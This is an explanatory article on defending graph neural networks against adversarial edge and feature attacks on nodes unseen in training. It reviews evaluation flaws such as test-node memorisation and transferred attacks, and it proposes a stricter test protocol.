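# Defending graph neural networks against adversarial attacks on nodes unseen in training

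## What does it mean to defend a graph neural network on nodes it has never seen?

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Papers and the citations between them form a graph, and so do bank accounts and the payments between them. Each node usually has features, which are numbers that describe, for example, which words occur in a paper or how old an account is. Node classification means predicting each node's class from its features and connections when only some nodes are labeled. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) lists typical cases: predicting the role of a protein in an interaction network, the type of a customer in an online shop and the topic of a scientific paper.

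A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graph data. It gains accuracy from the edges, because connected nodes often belong to the same class. The edges also give an attacker more ways to mislead the model. To make a trained image classifier misread a picture, an attacker ordinarily has to alter that picture, but in a graph, a fraudster can hijack a few accounts and manipulate them so that the model misjudges a different account he does not control. This example comes from Zügner and colleagues, who presented the first study of attacks on graphs with node features.

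Many defences followed, and by early 2023 Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) had categorised 49 of them in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*. Many of the experiments in this field use one fixed citation graph, with the test nodes visible during training. At a bank, however, new accounts and transactions keep appearing, as Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditVotes*, and the model has to classify them without having seen them in training. A defence is useful there only if it still works for accounts opened after training.

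### Message passing, and why the weights fit a new node

Most graph neural networks work by message passing: at each step, a node updates its representation from those of its neighbours. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one general scheme, which a single formula can express:

$$h_v^{(k+1)} = U_k\left(h_v^{(k)},\; \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_k\left(h_v^{(k)}, h_u^{(k)}, e_{uv}\right)\right)$$

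Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after $k$ steps, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ holds any features of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The function $M_k$ computes a message from each neighbour, and $U_k combines the sum of the messages with the node's previous representation. The initial representation $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's features. After one step, the representation depends on the node's immediate neighbours, and after two steps it also depends on their neighbours.

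The best-known instance is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Its layer is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

The matrix $H^{(l)}$ has one row per node. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, plus a 1 on the diagonal so that every node counts as its own neighbour. $\tilde{D}$ holds the resulting degrees (the number of links of each node, the self-link included), $W^{(l)}$ is the matrix of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. For a single node the formula is easier to read:

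$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v \tilde{d}_u}}\, h_u^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

The node takes a weighted sum over itself and its neighbours, giving less weight to neighbours with many links, and multiplies the result by $W^{(l)}$.

Whether a GCN can handle a late arrival comes down to the shape of $W$. In a two-layer GCN the first weight matrix has as many rows as there are features and as many columns as there are hidden units; the second runs from hidden units to classes. Take Cora, a standard citation graph with 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 word features and 7 topics. With 64 hidden units the two matrices are 1,433 × 64 and 64 × 7, or 92,160 numbers altogether. The figure 2,708 does not enter into it. When paper number 2,709 arrives, $H$ gains a row, $\tilde{A}$ gains a row and a column, the degrees need recomputing, and the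 old weights run as before. (The papers that the newcomer cites will get slightly different outputs too, since their own neighbourhoods have changed.)

GraphSAGE, the model of Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, aims at new nodes from the outset. Each layer does two things:

$$h_{N(v)}^k = \text{AGGREGATE}_k\left(\{h_u^{k-1} : u \in N(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^k = \sigma\left(W^k \cdot \text{CONCAT}(h_v^{k-1}, h_{N(v)}^k)\right)$$

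GraphSAGE first combines the neighbours' vectors into one, for instance by taking their mean, then concatenates the result with the node's own vector and multiplies by $W^k$. It samples neighbours at random to keep the amount of computation per batch fixed; the main experiments used two layers with samples of 25 and 10. The size of $W^k$ depends on the lengths of the two concatenated vectors and, again, not on the number of nodes.

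Hamilton and colleagues also give a variant that averages the node together with its neighbours:

$$h_v^k = \sigma\left(W \cdot \text{MEAN}\left(\{h_v^{k-1}\} \cup \{h_u^{k-1} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

By their own account, this differs from the GCN layer only by a minor normalisation constant. Both models are inductive, meaning their learned weights can be applied to nodes and graphs that were not used in training.

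Some models work only on the nodes they were trained on. DeepWalk and similar embedding methods learn a separate vector for every node, so a new node has no vector without further training. A GCN has the same limitation if each node's only feature is a unique identifier, as in Kipf and Welling's timing runs on random graphs. The first weight matrix then has one row per training node, and a new node has no row. The argument about weights therefore holds only if the features are of a kind that a new node also has, such as words, amounts or dates.

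### Two meanings of "transductive"

In the transductive setting, the test nodes are present during training, with their features and edges but without their labels. The standard Cora experiment is transductive. The model trains on 20 labelled papers per topic, 140 in all, but every training step uses the features of all 2,708 papers and the links between them. The aim is to fill in the missing labels in a graph whose nodes and edges are already known. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are added only after training.

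Both terms describe what data the model had, but the literature also uses "transductive" as a label for the GCN itself. Kipf and Welling accurately called their task transductive node classification. A year later Hamilton and colleagues wrote of the "transductive GCN framework". Their reasons were that people had so far applied GCNs only to fixed graphs and that the exact algorithm needs the full graph Laplacian, a matrix computed from all the edges, during training. Chen, Ma and Xiao (2018), in *FastGCN*, were more careful, writing that a GCN learns from training and test data together "at least as the authors proposed". Their method samples nodes so that it can train without the test data, and it can then run the full GCN architecture on a new node.

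The loose usage persists in work on defences. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Inductive Robustness*, motivate their model by saying that existing defences built on the GCN inherit its transductive limits and "can't handle unseen nodes". This is wrong about the GCN itself. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary GCN on the citation graph Cora-ML with the test nodes removed. When those nodes were added back, the GCN classified 82.5% of them correctly. A particular defence may still be unable to handle nodes added to the graph, but the cause is then something the defence adds to the GCN, so each defence needs to be checked separately.

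The survey *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020) accepts that GCNs can be used in inductive settings, but notes that the learned filters "might strongly rely on the Laplacian used for training". The weights can always be applied to a new node, but the formula doesn't guarantee accurate predictions there. How much accuracy a GCN loses has to be measured, and presumably depends on how closely the new neighbourhoods resemble the old ones.

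### Three ways for a graph to be new

"Inductive" covers several situations, and they are not equally hard. Gosch and colleagues put them into one formula. After training on a graph $\mathcal{G}$ with labels $y$, the world produces a new graph $\mathcal{G}'$ with labels $y'$, and the model should make as few mistakes as possible, on average, over the set $\mathcal{I}$ of new nodes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\mathcal{G}', y') \sim \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{G}, y)} \left[\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \ell_{0/1}\left(f_\theta(\mathcal{G}')_i, y'_i\right)\right]$$

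The loss $\ell_{0/1}$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. To measure robustness, they place a maximum over all permitted changes to $\mathcal{G}'$ inside the expectation. This order means that the defender has to choose the weights $\theta$ before knowing which graph will arrive, while the attacker picks the worst change after seeing the graph.

In a growing graph, the existing nodes and edges stay the same while new nodes join. Chen and colleagues give the examples of new members of a social network, new products in a recommender system and new drugs awaiting tests. A new node often has neighbours that were in the training data, which helps the classifier but also means an attacker can reach the new node through old ones.

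The existing parts of an evolving graph also change, as when old accounts make new payments or old users edit their profiles. These changes are a greater problem for defences that compare the current graph with a stored clean copy, because the copy goes out of date and a legitimate change can look like a malicious one.

The remaining case is an entirely new graph, drawn independently of the first. Only the weights carry over. Hamilton and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the protein interactions of one organism and then applied to another, and they tested GraphSAGE on protein graphs it had never seen. The new graph must have the same kind of features, or the weight matrices will not fit.

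Most experiments on defences simulate a growing graph by hiding part of a known one. Gosch and colleagues label 20 nodes per class for training and another 20 for validation, set aside 10% of all nodes for testing, and keep the rest as unlabelled training nodes. They add the validation and test nodes to the graph only when evaluating on them. Lai and colleagues also keep validation and test nodes entirely out of training. Good results under such a protocol are decent evidence that a defence will work on new nodes in the same graph, such as new accounts at a bank, but much weaker evidence that it will work on a different bank's graph.

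### What the attacker changes, and when

An attacker can change a graph's edges or its nodes' features. Zügner and colleagues call these structure attacks and feature attacks. Most defences address only edges. Of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues examined in detail, only one was proposed in a paper that also discusses features.

Timing matters just as much. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) draws the line at training: an evasion attack comes after it, a poisoning attack before it. The difference is plain in the attacker's optimisation problem. For evasion it is

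$$\max_{\tilde{A} \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde{A}, X), y\right) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(A, X), y\right)$$

where $A$ is the clean adjacency matrix, $\tilde{A}$ the altered one, $X$ the features and $\Phi(A)$ the set of changes that the attacker may make. The weights $\theta^*$ come from the clean graph and stay put. For poisoning, $\tilde{A}$ replaces $A$ in the training loss too, so that every change the attacker considers leads to a different trained model. That is one optimisation nested inside another, and it is usually much harder to solve.

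Evasion is usually paired with the inductive setting and poisoning with the transductive one. Zügner and colleagues explain that when the test nodes are part of the training data, tampering with them also tampers with training, so it is unrealistic to assume a fixed model. But poisoning can also happen in the inductive setting, for example if somebody corrupts a bank's records before training and the bank then applies the poisoned model to new accounts. Many papers have also studied evasion in the transductive setting, where a model can score perfectly by memorising the clean training graph.

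An injection attack adds malicious nodes to a graph without changing the existing nodes and edges, so a model that has to accept new nodes may receive some created by an attacker. According to *TDGIA* (2021), which proposes such an attack, the 2020 KDD Cup competition introduced this scenario in a track that drew hundreds of attack and defence submissions. In the competition, the attack took place after training, which makes it an evasion attack. There is also a poisoning version, called Node Injection Poisoning Attack.

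### A worked example with five numbers

Suppose each account has one feature, a suspicion score. The model's only layer uses the GraphSAGE variant that averages an account's score with its neighbours' scores, with the weight set to 1 and no non-linear function. The model flags an account as fraudulent when this average is above 0.

A new account arrives with score 1. It has exchanged money with two other accounts, both with score 1. The average including itself is (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1, and the model flags it. Now the owner sends small payments to two very respectable businesses, each with score −3. The average becomes

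$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 - 3 - 3}{5} = -0.6$$

and the account passes as honest. Its own score is the same as before and so are the weights of the model. Two false edges did all the work.

The same arithmetic applies to the other attacks. If the owner deletes the two genuine edges, the average is still 1, the account's own score, so deletion achieves nothing here. This agrees with Lai and colleagues' remark that most attacks on graph neural networks add edges more often than they remove them. A feature attack on the account itself would have to push its score below −2. The owner could instead attack indirectly by lowering the scores of both genuine neighbours below −0.5, which Zügner and colleagues call an influencer attack. In an injection attack, the owner creates the two accounts with score −3 instead of finding them. A poisoning attack could leave the average at 1 and corrupt the training data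 until the learned boundary is above 1.

### Budgets

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may rewrite the whole graph, so every robustness figure presupposes a budget. Zügner and colleagues count altered feature entries and altered edges together and cap the total at $\Delta$:

$$\sum_u \sum_i |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

Others count only edges, often as a fraction of the edges in the graph, as *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) does. Lai and colleagues set separate limits on added and deleted edges.

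A global budget caps the changes in the graph as a whole, and a local budget caps them around each node. (The same terms can also describe the target of an attack. A global attack tries to spoil the predictions for the entire test set, and a local attack targets one node.) If there is only a global budget, an attacker can concentrate the changes on a few nodes and replace their entire neighbourhoods. Gosch and colleagues count 798 changes in a budget of 5% of the edges on Cora-ML, where the average node has 5.68 links and most nodes have fewer than three. When a node's whole neighbourhood has been replaced, it is doubtful whether the model is wrong to change its prediction, since the node's connections are now those of a different node.

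In the example above, the result depends on the attack budget. The account had two genuine links, so two false ones amount to 100% of its degree. Mujkanovic and colleagues allow that many in the local attacks they report as their main results, and with that budget the model misclassifies the account. For most datasets, Gosch and colleagues allow half the degree, rounded down, which is one edge for this account. One false edge to a node with score −3 gives (1 + 1 + 1 − 3) / 4 = 0, exactly on the decision boundary. Robust accuracy, the share of test nodes classified correctly after an attack, therefore means little unless the attack and its budget are reported with it.

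### Adaptive and transferred attacks

The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters too. An attacker prepares a transferred attack on a surrogate model, typically an undefended GCN, and then tries it on the defended model. An attacker optimises an adaptive attack against the defended model itself, taking every defensive measure into account.

Some defences remove suspicious edges before the classifier runs. Jaccard-GCN, for example, drops edges between nodes whose features have too little in common. In the five-number example, suppose the defence drops any edge between nodes whose scores differ by more than 3. The attack prepared on the undefended model uses two nodes with score −3. Each differs from the new account by 4, so the filter removes both edges, the average returns to 1 and the defence appears to work perfectly. An attacker who knows the rule picks two nodes with score −2 instead.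 They differ from the account by exactly 3, so both edges survive. The average is then (1 + 1 + 1 − 2 − 2) / 5 = −0.2, and the account gets through with the same budget of two edges.

This is why *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* warns that transferred attacks can give a false impression of robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues explain that an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a stronger attack tightens that bound. Surviving a weak attack is therefore very little evidence that a defence works. They acknowledge that transferred attacks are useful in security work, since a real adversary seldom knows everything about the model and the data.

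Liu and colleagues note that graphs perturbed with a GCN as the surrogate can also mislead inductive models. So an architecture that accepts new nodes is necessary for defending them, but it offers no protection by itself.

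## Why can a defence look robust in a test and fail on new nodes?

Researchers usually test a defence by attacking a graph and counting the test nodes that the model still classifies correctly. Two flaws have inflated many of the published counts. The model has often trained on the clean test nodes and can score well by remembering them, which doesn't help it classify nodes that arrive later. The attacker has also often designed the false edges to fool a different model, so the attack hardly tests the defence.

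### Perfect robustness from a stored copy

In the transductive setting, the defender has the whole clean graph, test nodes included, before any evasion attack takes place. Gosch and colleagues point out that such an attack is then trivial to defeat. Take any trained classifier $f_\theta$ and save a copy of the clean graph $\mathcal{G}$ next to it. Whenever a graph $\tilde{\mathcal{G}}$ comes in for classification, throw it away and run the classifier on the saved copy:

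$$\tilde{f}_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}}) = f_\theta(\mathcal{G})$$

No change to the graph can alter these predictions, because the classifier never reads the changed graph.

Stating the result exactly takes two error counts. Let $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})$ be the set of graphs that the attacker can produce within the budget, and let $e(f, \tilde{\mathcal{G}})$ be the number of test nodes that a classifier $f$ gets wrong when it reads the graph $\tilde{\mathcal{G}}$. The clean error and the error under the worst attack are

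$$E_{\text{clean}}(f) = e(f, \mathcal{G}), \qquad E_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}} \in \mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})} e(f, \tilde{\mathcal{G}})$$

Proposition 1 says that for any graph neural network $f_\theta$,

$$E_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta) = E_{\text{clean}}(\tilde{f}_\theta) = E_{\text{worst}}(\tilde{f}_\theta)$$

The modified model makes the same mistakes as the original on the clean graph, so its clean accuracy is unchanged. Even the worst attack, at any budget, causes no further mistakes, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy.

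Proposition 2 compares the trick with adversarial training, which looks for the weights that minimise $E_{\text{worst}}$. That is a hard problem, since every candidate set of weights has its own worst attack. The proof is short. An attacker is always free to leave the graph alone, so $E_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta) \le E_{\text{worst}}(f_\theta)$ for all weights, and the same inequality holds between the two minima. Now train in the ordinary way, find the weights $\theta^*$ with the smallest clean error, and add the stored copy. Then

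$$E_{\text{worst}}(\tilde{f}_{\theta^*}) = E_{\text{clean}}(f_{\theta^*}) = \min_\theta E_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta) \le \min_\theta E_{\text{worst}}(f_\theta)$$

So a model that has never trained on an attacked graph does at least as well as the best model that adversarial training could possibly find. (This assumes that ordinary training really reaches the smallest clean error on the test nodes, which nobody can guarantee in practice. Proposition 1 needs no such assumption.)

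Nobody would deploy this as a defence, because the stored copy does not reflect legitimate changes any more than malicious ones. If an honest account turns to fraud, it will still be classified as honest. Yet this method scores perfectly on a transductive evasion test, which cannot distinguish it from a good defence. Gosch and colleagues add that robustness to evasion matters mainly where the graph can change naturally, because an attacker can pass off a malicious change as an ordinary one only in such graphs.

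### Why the trick fails on a new node

In the inductive setting, the error under attack becomes an expectation over the graphs that may arrive after training:

$$E_{\text{worst}}(f_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(\mathcal{G}', y')} \Big[\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}' \in \mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G}')} e(f_\theta, \tilde{\mathcal{G}}')\Big]$$

Here $e$ counts only mistakes on nodes that joined after training. The stored graph $\mathcal{G}$ has no rows for these nodes, so running the classifier on $\mathcal{G}$ gives no predictions for them.

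The defender could use the stored copy for the old part of the graph and attach each new node by the edges it arrives with. This blocks an attacker who rewires old nodes, but not one who chooses a new node's edges. In the five-number example, the owner of the suspicious account made the two payments to respectable businesses himself, and no earlier clean record of the account exists to expose them. Storing more graphs doesn't help much either, since the expectation covers every graph that might arrive. Gosch and colleagues conclude that neither proposition carries over to the inductive setting.

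### Self-training leaks the clean test nodes

Real defences rarely store the graph outright, but some of them store a good part of it in their weights. The usual route is self-training. A first model $f_{\theta'}$ trains on the few labelled nodes and predicts a label, known as a pseudo-label, for every unlabelled node. A second model then trains on all nodes, true labels and pseudo-labels together. Earlier work on adversarial training for graphs combined the two methods, which gives the objective

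$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}} \in \mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})} \Big[\sum_{i \in L} \ell(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})_i, y_i) + \sum_{j \in U} \ell(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})_j, p_j)\Big]$$

Here $L$ and $U$ are the labelled and unlabelled nodes, $\ell$ is the training loss, and $p_j = f_{\theta'}(\mathcal{G})_j$ is the pseudo-label of node $j$. The second sum rewards the model for matching, on an attacked graph, the first model's predictions on the clean graph. In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes are the test nodes. The objective is therefore a softer version of the stored copy that saves the clean predictions instead of the clean edges.

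To find out how much this mattered, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. For adversarial training, they attacked the graph using projected gradient descent (PGD), with a budget of 10% of the edges. PGD treats every possible edge change as a number between 0 and 1, adjusts these numbers to raise the model's error, and cuts them back to the budget after each step. Self-training alone produced most of the gain in robust accuracy. Adding adversarial training increased the gain only slightly, and adversarial training without self-training could leave the GCN less robust than normal training did. The pattern was the same for other architectures, for a training budget of 5%, and for the citation graph Citeseer.

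These results cast doubt on more than one paper. Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier works on adversarial training for graph neural networks, and all eight used the transductive setting.

Self-training is still legitimate when the test nodes are absent during training, because the pseudo-labels then belong to other nodes and leak nothing about the test. Gosch and colleagues repeated the comparison under this condition, using an attack called PR-BCD, a version of PGD that saves memory by considering a random block of possible edges at a time. The table gives the robust accuracy on new Cora nodes when the number of edges the attacker may change is 25% of the number the test nodes have. GPRGNN is a more flexible architecture that learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance in the graph.

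| Training | GCN | GPRGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Self-training | 48.7% | 60.8% |
| Self-training and adversarial training | 49.1% | 66.3% |

For the GCN, nearly all of the gain again comes from self-training, but this time the gain is genuine. For GPRGNN, adversarial training seems to add another 5.5 points, though these are averages over only three splits, and the standard error of the self-training figure alone is 3 points.

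### GPRGNN keeps its accuracy without the edges

Gosch and colleagues also showed that memorisation can reach the theoretical extreme in practice. In the transductive setting, they trained GPRGNN with pseudo-labels against an attacker who could make up to as many changes as the graph has edges, then tested the trained model with several attacks.

On Cora, the model classified 82.0% of test nodes correctly on the clean graph. With an attack budget of 100% of the edges, its accuracy was 81.7% under PGD and 80.6% under the most damaging attack tested. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.9% at worst on Cora-ML, and from 71.8% to 71.0% on Citeseer. A GCN trained in the same way lost accuracy rapidly.

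Figures like these are suspicious. After that many changes, the edges carry little reliable information, so the model must be relying on something else. The node's own features do not seem to be enough to explain the result. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network that uses only those features, so attacks on edges cannot affect it. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* puts the accuracy of an MLP on Cora-ML at around 60%, about 20 points below what GPRGNN kept.

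Gosch and colleagues attribute the rest of the apparent robustness to memorization. GPRGNN can give all its weight to distance zero, which turns it into an MLP, and this MLP had trained on the features of every test node together with a pseudo-label from the clean graph. Because the list of words in a paper is close to unique, the model can use it to recognize the paper and recall its pseudo-label.

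The model has no stored answer for the word list of a paper that arrives after training. It must rely on whatever general rule it has learned from words to topics, and it has learned to give little weight to the edges that would have helped. It would probably score about the same as an MLP, which is well below an undefended GCN on a clean graph. So the model with the best robust accuracy in the transductive test could be among the worst for new nodes, even without an attacker.

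### Attacks prepared on the wrong model

The other flaw is that a defence can survive an attack because the attack was not designed to defeat it. Withholding the test nodes would not fix this.

Image researchers learned this earlier. As Mujkanovic and colleagues recount, Carlini and Wagner used attacks designed for each defence to show that ten methods for detecting manipulated images were easy to get round, and Athalye and colleagues later broke seven of nine defences in the same way. Graph researchers mostly kept using transferred attacks, which were so common that papers often did not mention the transfer. The *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) also studies only transferred attacks, according to Mujkanovic and colleagues.

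Typical results from that period look encouraging. In *GNNGuard* (2020), which introduced the defence of that name, an attack on Cora lowers the accuracy of a GCN from 82.6% to 57.8%. Accuracy under attack is 68.4% with the Jaccard filter, 67.8% with a low-rank defence and 71.4% with GNNGuard. Only RGCN, at 57.1%, does not improve accuracy.

Mujkanovic and colleagues generally took the most cited defence from each category in their survey, seven in all. They chose the defences before running any experiments, so they could not pick the weak ones. They left out adversarial training, partly because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would require an extreme amount of computation. They tuned each defence to be as robust as possible at the same clean accuracy, and tuned the undefended GCN as well. Then they built an attack for each defence.

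### Building an attack on each defence

Some defences took very little effort to break. Against Jaccard-GCN, the attacker only has to consider edges that pass the feature filter, and a first working attack took half an hour. An ordinary gradient attack on the defended model broke RGCN, which represents each node by a probability distribution to reduce the influence of uncertain features.

SVD-GCN took three days. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, built from the matrix's $r$ most important eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_r$, on the theory that false edges live in the part that the approximation discards. A standard attack wastes its budget on edges that vanish in this way. Gradients are little help, because they become very unstable when computed through the decomposition. Mujkanovic and colleagues got round both problems by estimating how much of each new edge would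 survive:

$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}$$

The entry $P_{jj}$ measures how well the retained eigenvectors represent node $j$. Suppose it is 0.9 for a hub with many links and 0.1 for an ordinary node. An edge between two ordinary nodes then has weight 0.1 and mostly disappears, an edge from an ordinary node to the hub has weight 0.5, and an edge between two such hubs has weight 0.9. The attack approximates the defended graph as the low-rank version of the clean graph plus the edge changes, each multiplied by its weight. This approximation gives usable gradients and steers the attack toward false links between nodes of very high degree.

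With other defences, the obstacle was mostly in the optimisation:

- ProGNN learns a cleaned-up graph together with the classifier. Poisoned edges worked only if the victim happened to train with the same random seed, so Mujkanovic and colleagues prepared the attack on several auxiliary models with different seeds.
- GNNGuard gives less weight to edges between nodes with dissimilar representations and drops the most dissimilar ones. The hard cut-off can suppress the gradient for exactly those edges that the attacker wants to examine, so they rearranged the computation to keep it.
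- GRAND trains on randomly deleted features. The randomness made the attack's gradients noisy, and fixing the random seed and starting from a successful attack on ProGNN solved this.
- Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median. Nodes that aren't yet neighbours have no gradient, so during the attack they computed distances to all nodes.

They made such changes only while searching for an attack. In the final evaluation, they ran each defence unmodified on the attacked graph.

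The attacker's loss also mattered. Maximising the ordinary training loss over the whole test set can waste edge changes on nodes that the model already misclassifies, because their loss can keep rising. Mujkanovic and colleagues used losses based on the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Their loss for whole test sets flattens out once a node is clearly misclassified, which leaves the budget for nodes that the model still classifies correctly.

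### What was left of the seven

To summarise robustness over many budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues drew a curve $c(b)$ of accuracy against the global budget $b$, always taking the strongest attack they had found. They then measured the area between the curve and the accuracy of an MLP:

$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \left(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\right) db$$

Here $b_0$ is the budget at which the defended model becomes no better than the MLP. Beyond that budget, a defender would do better to discard the edges. For attacks on single nodes, the measure was the whole area under the curve.

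Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Under global attack, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others made no meaningful difference. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another, when attacks could change at most 5% of the edges. In the GNNGuard paper, the low-rank defence kept an accuracy of 67.8%. The two experiments used different budgets and different versions of Cora, but those differences can hardly explain a gap of more than 40 points.

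Mujkanovic and colleagues present most of their results for single defences in plots, with few exact values. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) gives some comparable numbers for adaptive attacks on single nodes in Cora-ML. As the attack budget grows, the share of targets that RGCN classifies correctly falls from 84.6% to 46.0%, 18.0%, 6.0% and 0%. The figures for ProGNN and Jaccard-GCN are almost the same. An undefended GCN also loses nearly every target once the budget is large enough, so a final score near zero doesn't by itself show that a defence is weak. The paper's finding that many defences are not significantly more robust than undefended models is stronger evidence.

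| Defence | How the adaptive attack gets through | What remains on Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Adds edges that pass the filter | 0.7% of single targets at the largest budget |
| SVD-GCN | Links nodes of very high degree | 24% and 9% of test nodes in two settings |
| RGCN | Follows the defended model's own gradient | 0% of single targets at the largest budget |
| ProGNN | Uses several auxiliary models | 0% of single targets at the largest budget |
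| GNNGuard | Links nodes with very similar features and deletes more edges | No meaningful gain over a GCN |
| GRAND | Starts from the attack on ProGNN | Some gain, with better results on Citeseer |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Computes distances to all nodes | Some gain, smaller than first reported |

Earlier testing probably helps explain why Soft-Median-GDC did comparatively well. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, which introduced the defence, had already attacked it directly and found it better than a GCN at every budget above 1% of the edges. Of the other six defences, only SVD-GCN was originally tested against an adaptive attack, and that attack did much less damage than the later one.

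The comparison with the GCN needs some care because many researchers have spent years attacking the GCN, while only Mujkanovic and colleagues had worked on attacking each defence. They therefore think their estimate of the GCN's robustness is closer to the truth than their estimates for the defences. If so, the defences will probably look worse as attacks on them improve.

The study corrects the weak attacks but not the other flaw, since the training graph still included the test nodes. This matters less for negative results, because a defence that fails on nodes whose clean features and edges it has already processed is unlikely to protect nodes it hasn't processed. But the gains of GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC need to be checked on nodes withheld from training before anyone relies on them for such nodes.

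### A benchmark that comes out the other way

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, May 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with more than 453,000 experiments covering seven attacks and eight recent defences on six graphs. GNNGuard, which had lost its advantage in the earlier study, was the best defence on the three citation graphs, where linked papers tend to share a topic, and GRAND was second best. Attacks limited to one edge per target changed an average of 5.01% of GNNGuard's correct predictions in the evasion setting and 5.92% in the poisoning setting. On Cora, the strongest one-edge evasion attack fooled an undefended GCN on 32.13% of the targets and GNNGuard on 8.13%.

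Ngo and colleagues ran their experiments carefully, using five random splits with three runs each and tuning every model on validation data before attacking it. For one attack on one architecture, tuning changed the misclassification rate by about 15 points on average. They also chose the 50 targets for each run to include nodes with very many and very few links, which earlier studies had neglected.

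But the attacker in this benchmark doesn't know the defence. Each attack method works on a fixed surrogate model, whatever model it later has to fool. Ngo and colleagues exclude attacks designed to get round a defence's core mechanism because they want to represent a practical situation in which neither side knows the other's method. They did also run an adaptive variant of one attack, PR-BCD, and its results differed only marginally from those of the transferred version. This result is inconclusive because, as the work on GNNGuard and SVD-GCN showed, following the gradient of a defended model may achieve little until the attacker has dealt with the component that spoils the gradient.

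Their results suggest that the transferred attacks may be weak against defences. As a sanity check, they included a naive attack that chooses edges by simple rules about degree and features, without optimisation. It caused the most errors of all seven attacks in 19 of 45 evasion settings with defences, and in 18 of 45 poisoning settings. The attacks that optimise every edge probably did worse in these settings because they were optimised for the wrong model.

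The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. GNNGuard filters edges between dissimilar nodes. An attack computed on an undefended GCN tends to add exactly such edges, so GNNGuard stops most of it. An attacker who knows about the filter links similar nodes instead, or deletes genuine edges, which no filter can restore. The 2026 figures are therefore somewhat reassuring for a bank worried about opportunists who know nothing about its model, but of little use if it expects an attacker to learn how the filter works.

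The attack budgets also differ. Ngo and colleagues allow between one and five edges per target, whereas Mujkanovic and colleagues scale the budget with the target's degree. For an account with ten links, the main local results in the earlier study would allow ten edges. This difference may partly explain the benchmark's finding that nodes with many links are much harder to fool. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that local attacks succeed about equally often on nodes of low and high degree when the budget grows with the degree.

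Robustness figures need to be reported alongside clean accuracy. On Chameleon, a graph in which linked nodes often belong to different classes, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was exactly zero under every attack because the defence had deleted all the edges. The benchmark counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a model that has stopped using the graph will never misclassify one of them under attack, however few there are.

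The benchmark provides no direct evidence of whether defences work on new nodes, because it is transductive, like the study by Mujkanovic and colleagues. It uses 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.

### A test that avoids both flaws

Gosch and colleagues withhold the test nodes and attack the defended model itself. Together with the attack methods of Mujkanovic and colleagues, this gives a workable procedure for evasion attacks.

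1. Remove the validation and test nodes from the graph, along with all their edges. Carry out everything that belongs to training on what remains. This includes computing pseudo-labels, cleaned graphs and low-rank approximations as well as fitting the weights. If the nodes have dates, withhold the most recent ones, as in the standard split of the large citation graph arXiv.
2. Add the validation nodes and use them to choose the settings. Gosch and colleagues attack these nodes during training too, and keep the weights that do best on the attacked graph. Give the undefended baseline equally careful tuning, or the defence will win by default.
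3. Add the test nodes and record the clean accuracy, with every filter or repair step running as it would in use.
4. Attack the complete defended model at several budgets, with a limit on the changes around each node as well as on the total. Start with cheap methods, such as trying every single edge change around a target, and then use gradient attacks, replacing any component that blocks the gradient while searching. Keep the strongest attack for each budget.
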